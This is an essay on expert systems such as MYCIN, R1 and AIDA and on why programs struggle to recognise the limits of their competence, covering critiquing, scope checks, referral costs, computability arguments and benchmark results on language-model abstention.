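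The second type of program, a critiquing system, lets the user solve the problem and comments on apparent errors. As Hägglund (1993) explains in *Introducing expert critiquing systems*, the program reviews the user's proposed decision against the known facts of the case, suggests improvements, and points out risks and alternatives. TEIRESIAS had commented in much the same way on the rules that experts typed in. The blood-bank program, AIDA (the Antibody Identification Assistant), monitored the user's steps towards an answer instead of waiting for the finished one.

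Suppose a technologist tests a patient's serum on a sample of red cells that carry antigen K but not antigen E, and sees no reaction. This is normally good evidence that the patient has no antibody against K, but it provides no evidence about an antibody against E. If the technologist crosses both antibodies off the list, a critiquing program can immediately warn that this sample could not rule out the antibody against E. The technologist can check the warning in seconds, because it concerns a step they have just taken and a sample they are looking at.

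Suppose the patient has an antibody against K that is too weak to react in this test. A program that rules out antibodies on request will cross it off without detecting the mistake, and the technologist may never look at that reaction. A critiquing program with the same faulty rule will also miss the mistake and will tell the technologist that the antibody should have been crossed off. That advice is wrong, but it reaches someone who had a reason for leaving the antibody on the list.

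In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) compared a group of technologists using the critiquing version of AIDA with a group that had no decision support. Across four cases, the AIDA group had a much lower rate of misdiagnosis (p < 0.000005). AIDA's knowledge was not fully adequate for one of the cases, and the AIDA group tended to do better on that case too, though Guerlain and colleagues call this only "a trend". They contrast it with the difficulty people usually have in recovering from a brittle program's faulty reasoning when the program does part of the task for them.

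The result on that one case matters most here and is also the least certain. It is encouraging that faulty criticism did not make the technologists perform worse, since the faulty route in Case 3 seems to have made some of the pilots perform worse. But AIDA was "not fully competent" on the case, so part of its criticism may still have been sound, which could account for the trend. A patient whose problem lay entirely outside AIDA's field would be a harder test. One blood-bank case and one flight are also little evidence of how people respond to brittle programs in general.

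### Disagreement as a warning

Guerlain and colleagues attribute AIDA's advantage to its users doing the task themselves. This meant the program could look for errors in their reasoning, and they had a basis for judging the program's. Neither check requires the program to assess its own competence. When two parties work separately and reach different answers, the disagreement shows that at least one of them has probably made a mistake, even if both are confident.

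In Case 3, nine of the ten sketchers chose something other than the program's eastern route. If the program had waited for them to finish and then compared their routes with its own, it would have displayed such a warning to all nine. Each pilot would already have had a worked-out alternative and a reason to examine why the two routes differed. In Case 2, the program could also have shown the sketchers who went south that a northern route would save eight minutes. Layton and colleagues did not build such a version, so we don't know whether the nine would have kept their own routes or switched to the program's.

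The warning fails when the user and the program make the same mistake. The sketcher who reached the eastern route on his own would have found that the program produced the same route, and would probably have felt more confident. Woods had raised a related doubt about users who work out their own solution and compare it with the machine's. This makes the person and the program duplicates of each other, and Woods asked whether two decision makers who work in different ways might be more reliable as a pair. AIDA's monitoring duplicates the user's work less than a second complete answer would. But if a technologist makes an error that AIDA has no rule for, AIDA gives no warning, and the technologist may take that as approval.

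A critiquing system can work with less knowledge than a program that solves the whole problem, since it can flag one bad step without being able to finish the analysis. But it loses most of the saving in labour. PUFF was useful partly because the physiologist no longer had to write each report from scratch, and with a critiquing version the physiologist would have had to interpret the tests first. The Authorizer's Assistant would have saved American Express very little if an authorizer had had to decide on every charge before the program critiqued the decision.

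Critiquing also needs a user who can attempt the problem. A mechanic using a critiquing version of the car program might look at the electric car, see the cable and decide to unplug it. The program might then flag that nobody had tested the starter battery, and the mechanic could dismiss the criticism. The owner had no diagnosis for the program to criticise.

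## Why was it hard to write down a system's limits?

Developers needed to write a program's limits into it when users could not attempt the problem themselves, but they rarely did. Greene analysed the problem with computability theory, and Lenat and Feigenbaum blamed brittleness on missing common sense. More modest, practical explanations concern what experts can put into words, what rules leave out, how exceptions multiply, and the burden of passing a case to a person.

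### What experts can put into words

Knowledge engineers got many of their rules by asking specialists how they did their jobs. A mechanic can answer by describing the last few cars that would not start. Mechanics find it harder to say where their method stops working, because that question also covers cars that have never come into the workshop.

Clancey (1982), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, describes a similar difficulty in medicine. He was building GUIDON, a program to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules, and he needed the reasons behind them. Physicians believed and followed the rules, but when he asked why a rule was correct, they very often could not explain it, or gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they consciously followed. Clancey's explanation is that the steps between evidence and conclusion generally stay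 the same from one problem to the next, so nobody needs to go through them each time. Likewise, if every car in the workshop has had a starter motor, the mechanic has had no reason to think about cars without one.

Lecoeuche and colleagues, in *Competence in Human Beings and Knowledge-Based Systems*, connect this with an experiment by Alan Schoenfeld. He asked people with different levels of skill to divide a triangle into two equal areas with a line parallel to its base. Some had all the knowledge they needed but wasted their time on bad ideas and never solved the problem. Others had no special expertise in geometry but avoided most dead ends by judging each new idea before pursuing it. The experts went straight to the solution. According to Lecoeuche and colleagues, experts have merged their knowledge with directions for using it, which makes them fast but makes the original knowledge hard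 to recover. Schoenfeld's experiment supports this explanation only indirectly, because he studied how people search for a solution and did not ask them to state the limits of a method.

Experts often state limits, which is the best argument against the view that limits were hard to write down. Davis noted in 1981 that people describe their rules as mostly right, with exceptions, and MYCIN's rules contained many such exceptions. For example, a rash of pinpoint spots is normally evidence that *Neisseria* bacteria are causing a patient's meningitis. But leukaemia can cause the same rash, so MYCIN's rule applied only if the patient did not have leukaemia. Clancey found these exceptions easy to pick out because they were usually written as negative conditions.

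This narrows the explanation but doesn't refute it. A doctor who has seen the rash in leukaemia patients can mention those cases. Experts tend to leave out the conditions that have held in every case they have met. The mechanic would have known immediately what happens when a car has no starter motor, but the knowledge engineer would have had to think of such a car to ask about it.

### Rules without reasons

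Even when an expert knows why a rule works, the rule itself usually does not include the reason. Clancey's main example is MYCIN's rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight. He reconstructs the reasoning behind it:

1. The drug binds chemically to growing bone.
2. This discolours the child's permanent teeth.
3. Discoloured teeth are an undesirable change to the body.
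4. The doctor should therefore not give the drug.

MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to young children contained only the child's age and the prohibition. If a six-year-old had a potentially fatal infection and tetracycline was the best drug for it, a doctor who knew the reason for the rule could weigh stained teeth against the child's life and break the rule. MYCIN could not make that comparison because its rule did not include the drug's effect on teeth.

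In that case the reason still holds, but something else outweighs it. In another of Clancey's examples, a condition that doctors had relied on stopped holding. Coccidioides meningitis, a fungal infection, was associated with travel to California's San Joaquin Valley. Then people in the San Francisco Bay Area caught it without going there, because unusual winds had carried the fungus to them. Travel had mattered only because it exposed people to the fungus. A human expert could work this out from a general understanding of infection, but a rule that linked travel directly to the disease would not include it.

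Clancey distinguishes four kinds of justification for MYCIN's rules, and some are more likely to lapse than others. A rule can rest on a definition, on the properties that identify a class of organisms, on a causal process, or on a fact about the world. Definitions are fairly safe. Facts about the world include social assumptions, which are not. One rule has five conditions:

- the patient has meningitis
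- the only evidence about its cause is circumstantial
- the infection is bacterial
- the patient is over 17
- the patient is an alcoholic

If all five conditions hold, there is some evidence for two particular bacteria. Only the last condition is medical evidence for them. The first three set the context, and the rule's writers added the age condition because they assumed that younger patients were not alcoholics. If a 16-year-old drinks heavily, the rule fails on age and the evidence goes unused. A program that recorded the age condition as a social assumption could flag it for review, but MYCIN stored all five conditions in the same form.

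Clancey compared six other programs, including CENTAUR and his own NEOMYCIN, and found that they, like MYCIN, did not represent the knowledge that justified their rules.

Developers could have written down at least some of this knowledge. Clancey built a program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by relating each one to a general account of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, reproduces there and causes symptoms. For the rule about alcoholism, it explained that drinking gives organisms from the mouth and throat access to the lungs and makes the patient more susceptible to infection. But the explanations were for human readers, who had to assume the rest of the process because most rules supplied evidence for only one step.

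It is also hard to decide where to stop adding reasons. Each step in the tetracycline chain has a further explanation, and Clancey notes that the chain soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds. Some of the reasons people give are wrong. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Research later discredited that explanation, although the association was still useful for diagnosis. A program that used the false reason to decide when the rule applied might have performed worse than one with no reason at all.

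A correct reason helps only if the program can check whether it applies to the case. To recognise the Bay Area infections, a program would have needed information about the wind, or at least a question about other ways the patient might have been exposed to the fungus. MYCIN's developers thought it performed well without any of this, and on routine cases the extra steps would usually have led to the same answer. They would have helped in unusual cases, which were the least likely to come up in testing.

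### Exceptions to the exceptions

The developers could add the missing exception and let MYCIN prescribe tetracycline to a young child whose life is in danger. But that exception should not apply if another drug would work equally well, unless the child is allergic to the other drug. The rule about the rash also gained exceptions. Besides excluding patients with leukaemia, it excluded those who also had a rash of larger purple patches, because the two rashes together make a virus more likely than *Neisseria*.

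Scope checks have exceptions too. The car program could refer every car without a combustion engine, which would deal with the electric car. But some hybrid cars have a combustion engine and no separate starter motor. They would pass the check, and the program would then apply rule 1 to look for a fault in a part they do not have.

Whether this process ever ends depends on how many exceptions each rule needs. Suppose each rule needs m exceptions on average, and every exception is a rule that needs m exceptions of its own. A rule base that starts with N rules will grow to

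N(1 + m + m² + m³ + …) = N / (1 − m),

provided that m is less than 1. With 250 rules to start with, the total is 500 if m is .5 and 2,500 if m is .9. If m is 1 or more, the work never ends. R1 grew from about 250 rules to about 750 as McDermott added special situations, which would correspond to an m of about .67. Not all of those situations were exceptions in this strict sense, so the figure is only illustrative, but it shows how a developer could be surprised by the amount of work even when there is an end to it.

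Adding layers of exceptions to a program's rules can make errors rarer. If the basic rules are wrong for one case in ten, and each layer corrects nine-tenths of the remaining errors, two layers reduce the errors to one case in a thousand. A company can reasonably stop there, but the program will still give a confident answer to that last case, with no indication that the developers stopped before writing an exception for it.

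A stronger reply is that a program can recognise an exception without being able to handle it. The mechanic would have to write a whole new rule base to diagnose electric cars, but only one rule to refer them. A referral rule can also be broader than a rule that gives an answer. MYCIN's developers could have told it to refer every young child with a dangerous infection, without working out which of them should have tetracycline. The growth of exceptions is therefore a better argument against trying to complete a rule base than against giving it a scope check. But broad referral rules also refer many cases that the program would have got right.

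### The price of a referral

An invented example shows a possible drawback of such a check. A program receives 1,000 cases. It is wrong on 5% of the 900 cases within its scope and on 80% of the 100 outside it. Its developers then add a check that refers 70 of the outside cases to people, but also mistakenly refers 100 of the cases within scope.

| | Cases | Errors without the check | Cases referred | Errors left in the program's answers |
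|---|---|---|---|---|
| In scope | 900 | 45 | 100 | 40 |
| Outside scope | 100 | 80 | 70 | 24 |
| Total | 1,000 | 125 | 170 | 64 |

Without the check, 12.5% of the answers are wrong. With it, the program makes 64 errors in 830 answers, or 7.7%, and refers the other 170 cases to people. If they get all of those right, the check prevents 61 errors, or one for about every 2.8 referrals. It is worth having if an error is more than 2.8 times as bad as a referral.

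Most of the waste comes from false alarms. Referring the 70 cases outside the program's scope prevents 56 errors, or one error for every 1.25 referrals. Referring the 100 cases within its scope prevents only five, or one for every 20 referrals. The receiving office cannot just send those 100 back, because someone has to look at each case to find out that the program could have handled it.

The check also becomes less worthwhile as unusual cases become rarer. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 cases are outside the program's scope and the check refers each kind of case at the same rate as before. It then refers 7 of them and 110 others, which prevents about 11 errors, with more than ten referrals for each error prevented. Developers who followed the usual advice and chose a narrow, routine task therefore also weakened the business case for a scope check.

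Some evidence suggests that companies thought this way. American Express listed fewer referrals among its aims for expert systems, and its managers could give the Credit Assistant more authority when the office was busy. Checks also took effort to build, and REFLECT needed ten specialists for a single room-planning program. Lecoeuche and colleagues quote a 1987 complaint that developers put most of their effort into how to do the job and little into how to be an assistant.

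Cost does not explain R1 or PUFF, however, because DEC and Pacific Medical Center were already paying people to check the output. A good check would have saved them money. In the invented example, such an organisation could use the check to cut the cases for review from 1,000 to 170, if it could tolerate 64 uncaught errors. The cost of referral also depends on the check's accuracy. Without false alarms, the same check would have referred only 70 cases, so part of the apparent economic obstacle is the difficulty of describing the program's limits accurately.

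### Do human experts do any better?

Defenders of expert systems could also question the critics' standard. A discussion of expert systems at the 1985 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) included the argument that human experts misjudge their limits too.

Tests of MYCIN and the Authorizer's Assistant had shown that experts make mistakes. Lecoeuche and colleagues define competence as the ability to decide and act, "established by someone else". By this definition, critics who wanted a program to find its limits entirely by itself were asking more of it than they would ask of a doctor, whose competence is established by other people.

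Doctors rarely work entirely alone, since colleagues comment on their decisions and other specialists can take over a case. Lecoeuche and colleagues give the example of a car accident, which may need a road engineer, a vehicle engineer and a psychologist. To work together efficiently, each must know their own limits and what the others can do. Otherwise they will waste time on problems a colleague could solve easily and pass on problems the colleague cannot solve. Expert systems mostly took part in such arrangements only by having their work checked.

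Error rates are also the wrong comparison, because an expert can make many mistakes on ordinary cases and still recognise a strange one. A fair test would give a program and a group of experts the same mixture of ordinary and unsuitable cases and count how many of the unsuitable ones each declined. MYCIN's evaluation used only meningitis cases, which were within the program's field. Clancey's account of the Bay Area infections favours the human experts, but it describes only one outbreak, which somebody did manage to explain.

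Human error reduces the value of referral. Suppose that in the example above, people get 20% of the 70 cases outside the program's scope wrong and, like the program, 5% of the other 100. They then make 14 errors on the first group and 5 on the second, so the check prevents 42 errors instead of 61, and preventing each error takes about four referrals instead of 2.8. Referral would become pointless only if people got as many of the outside cases wrong as the program does.

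### Programs that learn instead of being told

Language models can be used to test whether the obstacle was what experts could put into words. They learn from very large amounts of text, so nobody has to interview a specialist or write a rule for each thing they can do. If writing knowledge by hand had been the whole obstacle, these models should be good at declining questions beyond their competence.

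*AbstentionBench* (2025) tested leading language models on questions they should have declined to answer, including maths problems with missing information and questions about events after their training data ended. Even the best models struggled, and larger ones did little better than smaller ones. More accurate models were also better at abstaining on the maths problems, but they tended to be worse at it on the questions about later events.

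The maths problems involve a missing fact, the kind of ignorance that expert systems could report most easily. A language model does not work through an explicit list of required facts. If a problem asks how far a train went and gives its speed but not its travel time, the model can produce a distance without detecting that the time is missing.

In *AbstentionBench*, training models to reason through a problem before answering improved their accuracy but made them worse at abstaining when a question was unanswerable. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found the same problem in later, mostly small models. It compared reasoning models with versions of the same models without the reasoning training, and traced the problem to that training. The models wrote at least as much reasoning about unanswerable questions as about answerable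 ones. Rewarding shorter reasoning improved abstention.

*AbstentionBench* reports that carefully written instructions also made models abstain more often. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes an intervention that increased abstention on unanswerable questions and cut the length of responses to them by 30–50%, usually with little change in accuracy on answerable ones. Larger models tended to abstain better in those tests, contrary to the findings of *AbstentionBench*, so the effect of size seems to depend on the models and questions.

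Improvement on one measure can also hide a loss on another. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models on 1,000 questions, some of which they could not answer from the supplied documents or their own knowledge. Special training raised one small model's rate of correct abstention from 35.7% to 89.3%. But the trained model attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, while every model without this kind of training attempted at least 78.7%.

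After the training, the model's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 50.3% to 52.2%. It should have risen much more if the model had learned to recognise the questions it would get wrong. The model abstained more often but was not much better at choosing when to abstain, like a scope check that refers more cases of every kind. Part of the loss arose because the training taught the model to abstain whenever the documents lacked the answer, while the test also accepted answers from the model's own knowledge.

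### From 4% to 59%

Leading models differed widely by late 2026. *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, had 6,000 questions in six fields, and the firm revised it in October 2026. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions that a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it failed to answer correctly.

According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 59% at its highest effort setting. Only one model was more accurate on the test, so an unusual lack of knowledge does not explain Astra's high rate. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate of any model in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), at 4%.

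Both models learned from data, yet one guessed about fifteen times as readily as the other. So removing the need to write knowledge by hand neither makes a program abstain nor prevents it from abstaining. This counts against the view that writing knowledge by hand was the whole obstacle, though it may still have been one of the obstacles for MYCIN. The scores don't explain why Argon guessed so much less, because the models differ in many ways besides their training in abstention.

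Blaming the experts is partly right for language models too, because they learn from text that people wrote, and people leave the same things unsaid in text as in interviews. But a model learns from many authors, some of whom will have written about electric cars, so it has wider coverage and does not depend on what one mechanic forgot. Wider coverage does not explain why a model that lacks an answer should make one up.

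The rates also need some care, because the same model can score differently on different questions. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives rates of 15% for Argon and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier Astra model, on the earlier version of the test. For the new version, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were public, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. Argon's rate fell to 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's was almost unchanged at 50%.

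A low rate can also come from declining too much. The rate ignores questions that a model declined but would have answered correctly, which are the equivalent of the 100 false alarms in the invented example. Combining the rates with each model's accuracy gives approximate results for every 1,000 questions:

| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Declined | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
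| GPT-6 Astra | Earlier | 630 | 189 | 181 | 43 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Earlier | 500 | 75 | 425 | 42 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Revised | 480 | 21 | 499 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Revised | 580 | 46 | 374 | 54 |

Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's next model, answered about 100 more questions correctly than Argon and got about 25 more wrong. It therefore had the higher hallucination rate, 11%, but also the higher overall score.

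All these questions also suited the models, in that each had a factual answer a model might have learned. Argon's 4% is good evidence that a learned program can often avoid guessing at a fact it lacks. But a test of factual recall does little to show whether a model would notice that the knowledge it has does not fit a case, which was the problem with the electric car.

The consequences of errors seem to matter for language models much as they did for American Express. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, it argued that most tests reward correct answers without penalising wrong ones, which gives models and the companies that train them an incentive to attempt every question. With no penalty, a guess with one chance in a hundred of being right still raises the expected score. If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, guessing raises it only when the chance of being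 right is above one in two. Even in the firm's overall index, accuracy on these questions has twice the weight of avoiding hallucination.

The overall scores in the table are close to the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, a measure in which each wrong answer cancels a right one. That is why GPT-6 Astra and Argon scored almost the same on the earlier version, although Astra gave more than twice as many wrong answers. In medicine the penalty for a wrong answer would be much higher. If a wrong answer did 20 times as much harm as a right answer did good, and declining did neither harm nor good, both models would have scored lower on the earlier version than a program that declined every question. On the revised version, Argon would have scored slightly higher than that program, and Carbon, despite its higher score in the table, would have scored lower.

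## Is there a limit in principle to what a program can know of its own competence?

Better methods or more money could have reduced most of the obstacles described so far. Some writers have argued for limits that no amount of effort would remove. One argument starts from what computers cannot compute, another from what a program cannot represent, and a third from the fact that any checker can itself be wrong.

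### Greene and the halting problem

Greene presented *On Recognizing Ignorance* at a NASA conference in Huntsville, Alabama, in November 1986. The abstract mentions computability theory, the study of what step-by-step procedures can and cannot solve, but does not give the argument. The argument below is therefore a reconstruction from the field's best-known result, Alan Turing's proof about the halting problem.

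The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose someone has written a competence assessor C. Given any program and any case, C always finishes, and it correctly predicts whether the program will reach an answer. A programmer could then write a program D, which takes the text of another program as its case and works as follows:

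1. D runs C to find out whether the other program reaches an answer when its case is its own text.
2. If C predicts an answer, D goes into an endless loop.
3. If C predicts no answer, D prints an answer and stops.

When D is given its own text as input, it loops forever if C predicts that it will answer, and answers if C predicts that it won't. C is wrong either way, so no such assessor can exist.

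The result carries over to expert systems whose rule language can imitate any program. For any program and input, one can write rules that carry out the program's steps one at a time, then add the rule "if the program has stopped, the starter battery is flat". This rule base reaches a diagnosis only if the program stops, so a module that could always predict whether a rule base would reach a diagnosis would also solve the halting problem.

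### What the proof leaves open

Turing proved that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will finish or run forever. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) draws a stronger conclusion than the proof supports, that machines cannot determine in advance whether they can find a solution or will search forever. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) relies on the same theorem but acknowledges that a procedure could still answer for some inputs. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) likewise argues that such limits rule out guarantees across all inputs but leave many individual cases solvable.

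The proof also requires a rule language without bounds, and many rule bases don't have one. The rules of the car program are propositional, so they combine fixed statements such as "there was frost overnight" and cannot create new ones. Ignoring the certainty factors, its four rules can reach only three different conclusions: a fault in the starting circuit, a flat battery, and no fuel reaching the engine. If the program goes through the rules repeatedly and adds whatever follows, each pass either adds at least one conclusion or adds nothing, in which case the program can stop. Four passes are therefore always enough to settle whether the owner will get a diagnosis, and with n possible conclusions, n + 1 passes are enough. This changes only if rules can keep creating new objects, such as ever longer lists.

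A time limit removes the obstacle even then, because one can find out whether a program answers within a million steps by running it for a million steps. But Greene wanted a system to recognise an unsuitable problem rapidly, and there is not always a shortcut. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, describe a program that queries a system A about whether the program itself will still be running after T steps. If A returns "yes", the program stops at once, and otherwise it loops forever. If A returned "yes" well before step T, the program would stop before step T and the answer would be false. So if A never gives a false answer, it must output "don't know" unless it takes nearly T steps. Yet anyone who trusts A can see that the program will run past step T, because it could stop earlier only if A's answer were false.

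This program is artificial, because it contains the system that is trying to predict it. OFFICE-PLAN's room allocations had no such feature, and comparing total floor space with total need was a good shortcut.

The remaining option is to let the assessor abstain. Panigrahy and Sharan call a system accurate if every answer it gives is correct, however often it abstains, so a system that always replies "don't know" is accurate but useless. They prove that any accurate system must abstain on some program that people who trust the system can easily show to be harmless. In the simplest version, the system always finishes running, and the program runs the system on the program's own code. It loops forever if the system answers that the program will stop, and otherwise stops at once. Either definite answer would be false, so the system has to abstain, and the program stops. A similar result holds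 for systems that give probabilities, even if the probabilities may be off by 0.25.

For a program that can refer cases to people, this is a mild restriction. It will sometimes refer a case needlessly, but Greene's aim of deferring to another expert allows for that. Panigrahy and Sharan present their results as worst-case results and accept that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting cases. Programmers already accept the same compromise. In a newsgroup discussion of the halting problem, Sabry and Ghuloum (2004) pointed out that checkers are still useful if they reject every program that never halts, along with some that do halt.

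The electric car shows another weakness in the argument. Solving the halting problem would let us predict that the car program reaches a diagnosis, which was never in doubt. Panigrahy and Sharan extend their proof to other properties of programs, such as whether a program for recognising prime numbers does so correctly. But whether a diagnosis of a flat battery is correct depends on the state of the car, not on a mathematical definition like that of a prime number.

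### Two cars with the same description

The argument from vocabulary concerns the link between the program and the car. Let d(x) be the description of car x that reaches the program, and let f be any procedure that uses only this description. The owner of the electric car and the owner of a petrol car with a flat battery give the same four answers, so:

d(electric car) = d(petrol car)

f(d(electric car)) = f(d(petrol car))

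The procedure f can produce the diagnosis or check whether to trust it. It can be a second rule base, a Bayesian network or an imaginary device that solves the halting problem. If f chooses at random, it refers both cars with the same probability. The proof requires only that f has no other source of information, so it holds however much computing power f has.

This is a small theorem of a kind John McCarthy wanted. His draft *Meta-epistemology in philosophy and artificial intelligence* (1985) proposed studying mathematically what a "knowledge-seeker" inside a world can find out about it, given its observations, actions, language, earlier beliefs and rules for adopting new ones. He hoped for theorems showing that a particular seeker would come to accept fact A but not fact B, and admitted that he had none yet. The proof about the two cars is much easier than what he had in mind because it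 holds the description fixed, while McCarthy also wanted to cover seekers that experiment and extend their language.

Even with a fixed description, the program can learn how often its answer is wrong. Suppose a garage follows up 1,000 cars with these four answers and finds that 40 were electric and the rest had flat batteries. The program cannot pick out the 40, but it can put the probability of a flat battery at .96. Even the best possible use of the four answers means treating all 1,000 cars alike. If an error is 20 times as bad as a referral, Chow's rule is to refer a case when the probability of error exceeds .05, so the program should answer in every case. If the number of electric cars later rises to 80, it should refer all 1,000, including the 920 it would have got right.

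### Denning on designers' blindness

The designers choose what goes into the description, and they can't deliberately include a difference that has never occurred to them. Denning (1988), in *Blindness in Designing Intelligent Systems*, argued that writing rules creates such gaps. He took the distinction between action and description from the philosopher Martin Heidegger, by way of Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores. People mostly act without conscious thought until something interrupts them. Rules are an observer's description of what they did, and that description leaves out part of the skill. Denning's example is a robot that has to hit home runs. Its designer will look for rules that relate the swing to the path of the ball, but a professional player might report only that the ball was "just hanging in the air".

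Denning also separated what people know they don't know, and have some way of finding out, from what they don't know they don't know, which they lack even the language to discuss. Since a program is written in a language, Denning concluded that designers cannot specify procedures for such cases. An expert system for medical diagnosis built before anyone understood the immune system could not recognise any immune disease. Unlike medical researchers, it could not eventually recognise the gap in its knowledge either.

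This seems right about specific procedures but too strong about general ones. That program's designers could not have written a rule for an immune disease, but they could have told it to refer any patient whose findings fitted no disease it covered. CENTAUR's check for unexplained results worked roughly like this. Such a procedure handles some cases its designers could not have named. It fails when the unknown disease produces exactly the recorded findings of a known one, and the proof about the two cars applies to that case.

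Denning doubted that combining existing expert systems would remove the blindness. If none of them has a term for a difference, the combined system won't have one either. But a rule base for electric cars would presumably need a term for the type of drive, so merging it with the car program could let the combined system ask which type a car has.

### New inputs, open questions and outcomes

People escape the limit by getting information from elsewhere. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) describes a false alarm on October 5, 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals, which the designers had not foreseen. Besides the radar report, the officials who met to assess the threat took into account that international tension was fairly low, that the system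 was new, and that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

Either a new sensor or better use of the old one might have helped. A radar echo takes about two and a half seconds to return from the moon, far longer than from a missile. If the equipment had recorded the full delay, the descriptions of the moon and a missile would have differed, and a check could have told them apart without any news from New York. The vocabulary argument applies only when a system has discarded the difference or failed to measure it.

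A question about the type of drive would be enough for the car program, but someone has to suspect that the answer matters. An open question about anything unusual requires less foresight from the designers, but the owner has to notice the plug symbol and think it worth mentioning. Some owners will mention a squeaky door instead, so a program that refers a car whenever it cannot interpret the owner's answer will also refer cars it could have diagnosed.

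Feedback on outcomes requires the least foresight. Denning suggested building a baseball robot that swings at balls, watches the results and gradually builds up experience. Smith's example is an industrial robot that reaches for a wheel on a conveyor belt and can use force sensors to check whether its picture of the wheel was right. He adds that learning from action requires adequate senses, the ability to assess the result, the means to revise one's concepts, and "the luxury of recovering from minor mistakes". A garage can recover from wrongly diagnosing a flat battery, but a missile-warning system cannot recover from launching a counter-attack in error.

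Revising the concepts may be the hardest of these requirements. After 40 failures, the car program would have evidence that something was wrong with its diagnosis, but no term for what the 40 cars had in common. McCarthy conjectured that in some worlds a knowledge-seeker must be able to propose things it cannot define from its experience, because otherwise it would never think of the experiments that would reveal them. For decades, many scientists regarded atoms as things of this kind. The car program could similarly propose a hidden type of car and ask the garage to look for it. This would take a different kind of program from MYCIN, but the proof about the two cars does not rule it out.

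### The limits of a checker

Any module that tests whether a case is within a program's competence has limits to its own competence. A second module could check the first, but it would need checking too. Developers have to stop adding modules at some point, so the last one goes unchecked.

Panigrahy and Sharan describe a precise version of this regress. Developers could train a new system, A′, to handle the program on which A had to abstain. The same construction then produces another program on which A′ must abstain, so the series has no final system.

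Suppose a program is wrong on 10% of its cases, and a fifth of these have the same descriptions as cases it gets right. Each checker in a series accepts those descriptions and catches 70% of the other errors that reach it. Ignoring false alarms, one checker reduces the uncaught errors to 4.4% of cases, two to 2.7%, and three to 2.2%. More checkers would bring the figure closer to 2% but never below it. Assuming 70% each time is generous, since checkers built by the same designers are likely to miss the same errors.

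The regress does end when the checker only has to determine what follows from the rules. A short argument shows that the four-pass procedure for determining whether the car program will reach a diagnosis is always right, so a second checker could not improve on it. But this guarantee does not cover whether the rules suit the car. Smith makes the same distinction about mathematical proofs that a program is correct. Such proofs show that the program agrees with its specification, but both can rest on the same mistaken model of the world.

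A checker can also be simpler and more reliable than the program it checks, if recognising a good answer takes less knowledge than finding one. Anyone can check a proposed allocation of rooms by adding up the space that the people in each room need. A voltmeter can test the diagnosis of a flat battery without any rules about frost or gear selectors. On the electric car, it would show that the small battery was fine, because it measures something the four answers left out. A voltmeter can still miss a fault, since a worn battery can show a normal voltage and fail under load. Judging one of MYCIN's recommendations, by contrast, took about as much medical knowledge as making it, so the evaluation needed eight experts.

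A simple check can still test the wrong thing. Smith imagines a program that must factor a number C into A and B, with the specification that A × B = C. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, even when C is so large that finding its factors takes a long search. But given 14, the program could return 1 and 14, which meet the specification. If its designers then exclude 1, it could return −1 and −14. Smith still considers proofs that a program meets its specification very useful, because trying to construct one forces designers to spell out their model, and they often find mistakes as they do.

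### Which limit applied to MYCIN and R1?

The halting problem did not keep MYCIN from recognising its limits. MYCIN searched for each fact at most once, so its search could not go on forever, and its developers could have let it decline whenever it was in doubt. They could not guarantee that a scope check was correct, because each checker would need another to check it, but they had no guarantee for the medical rules either and used those anyway.

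Only the vocabulary argument applies to every finite rule base, since each has a fixed set of terms and another case can always differ in some respect that those terms leave out. R1 ran into this limit when its input left out the customer's intended use. No check on the list of parts could reliably have told a project order from an ordinary order with the same parts. MYCIN's advice on cholera was a different kind of failure, because the program had the name of the bacteria and one more rule could have used it to refer the patient.
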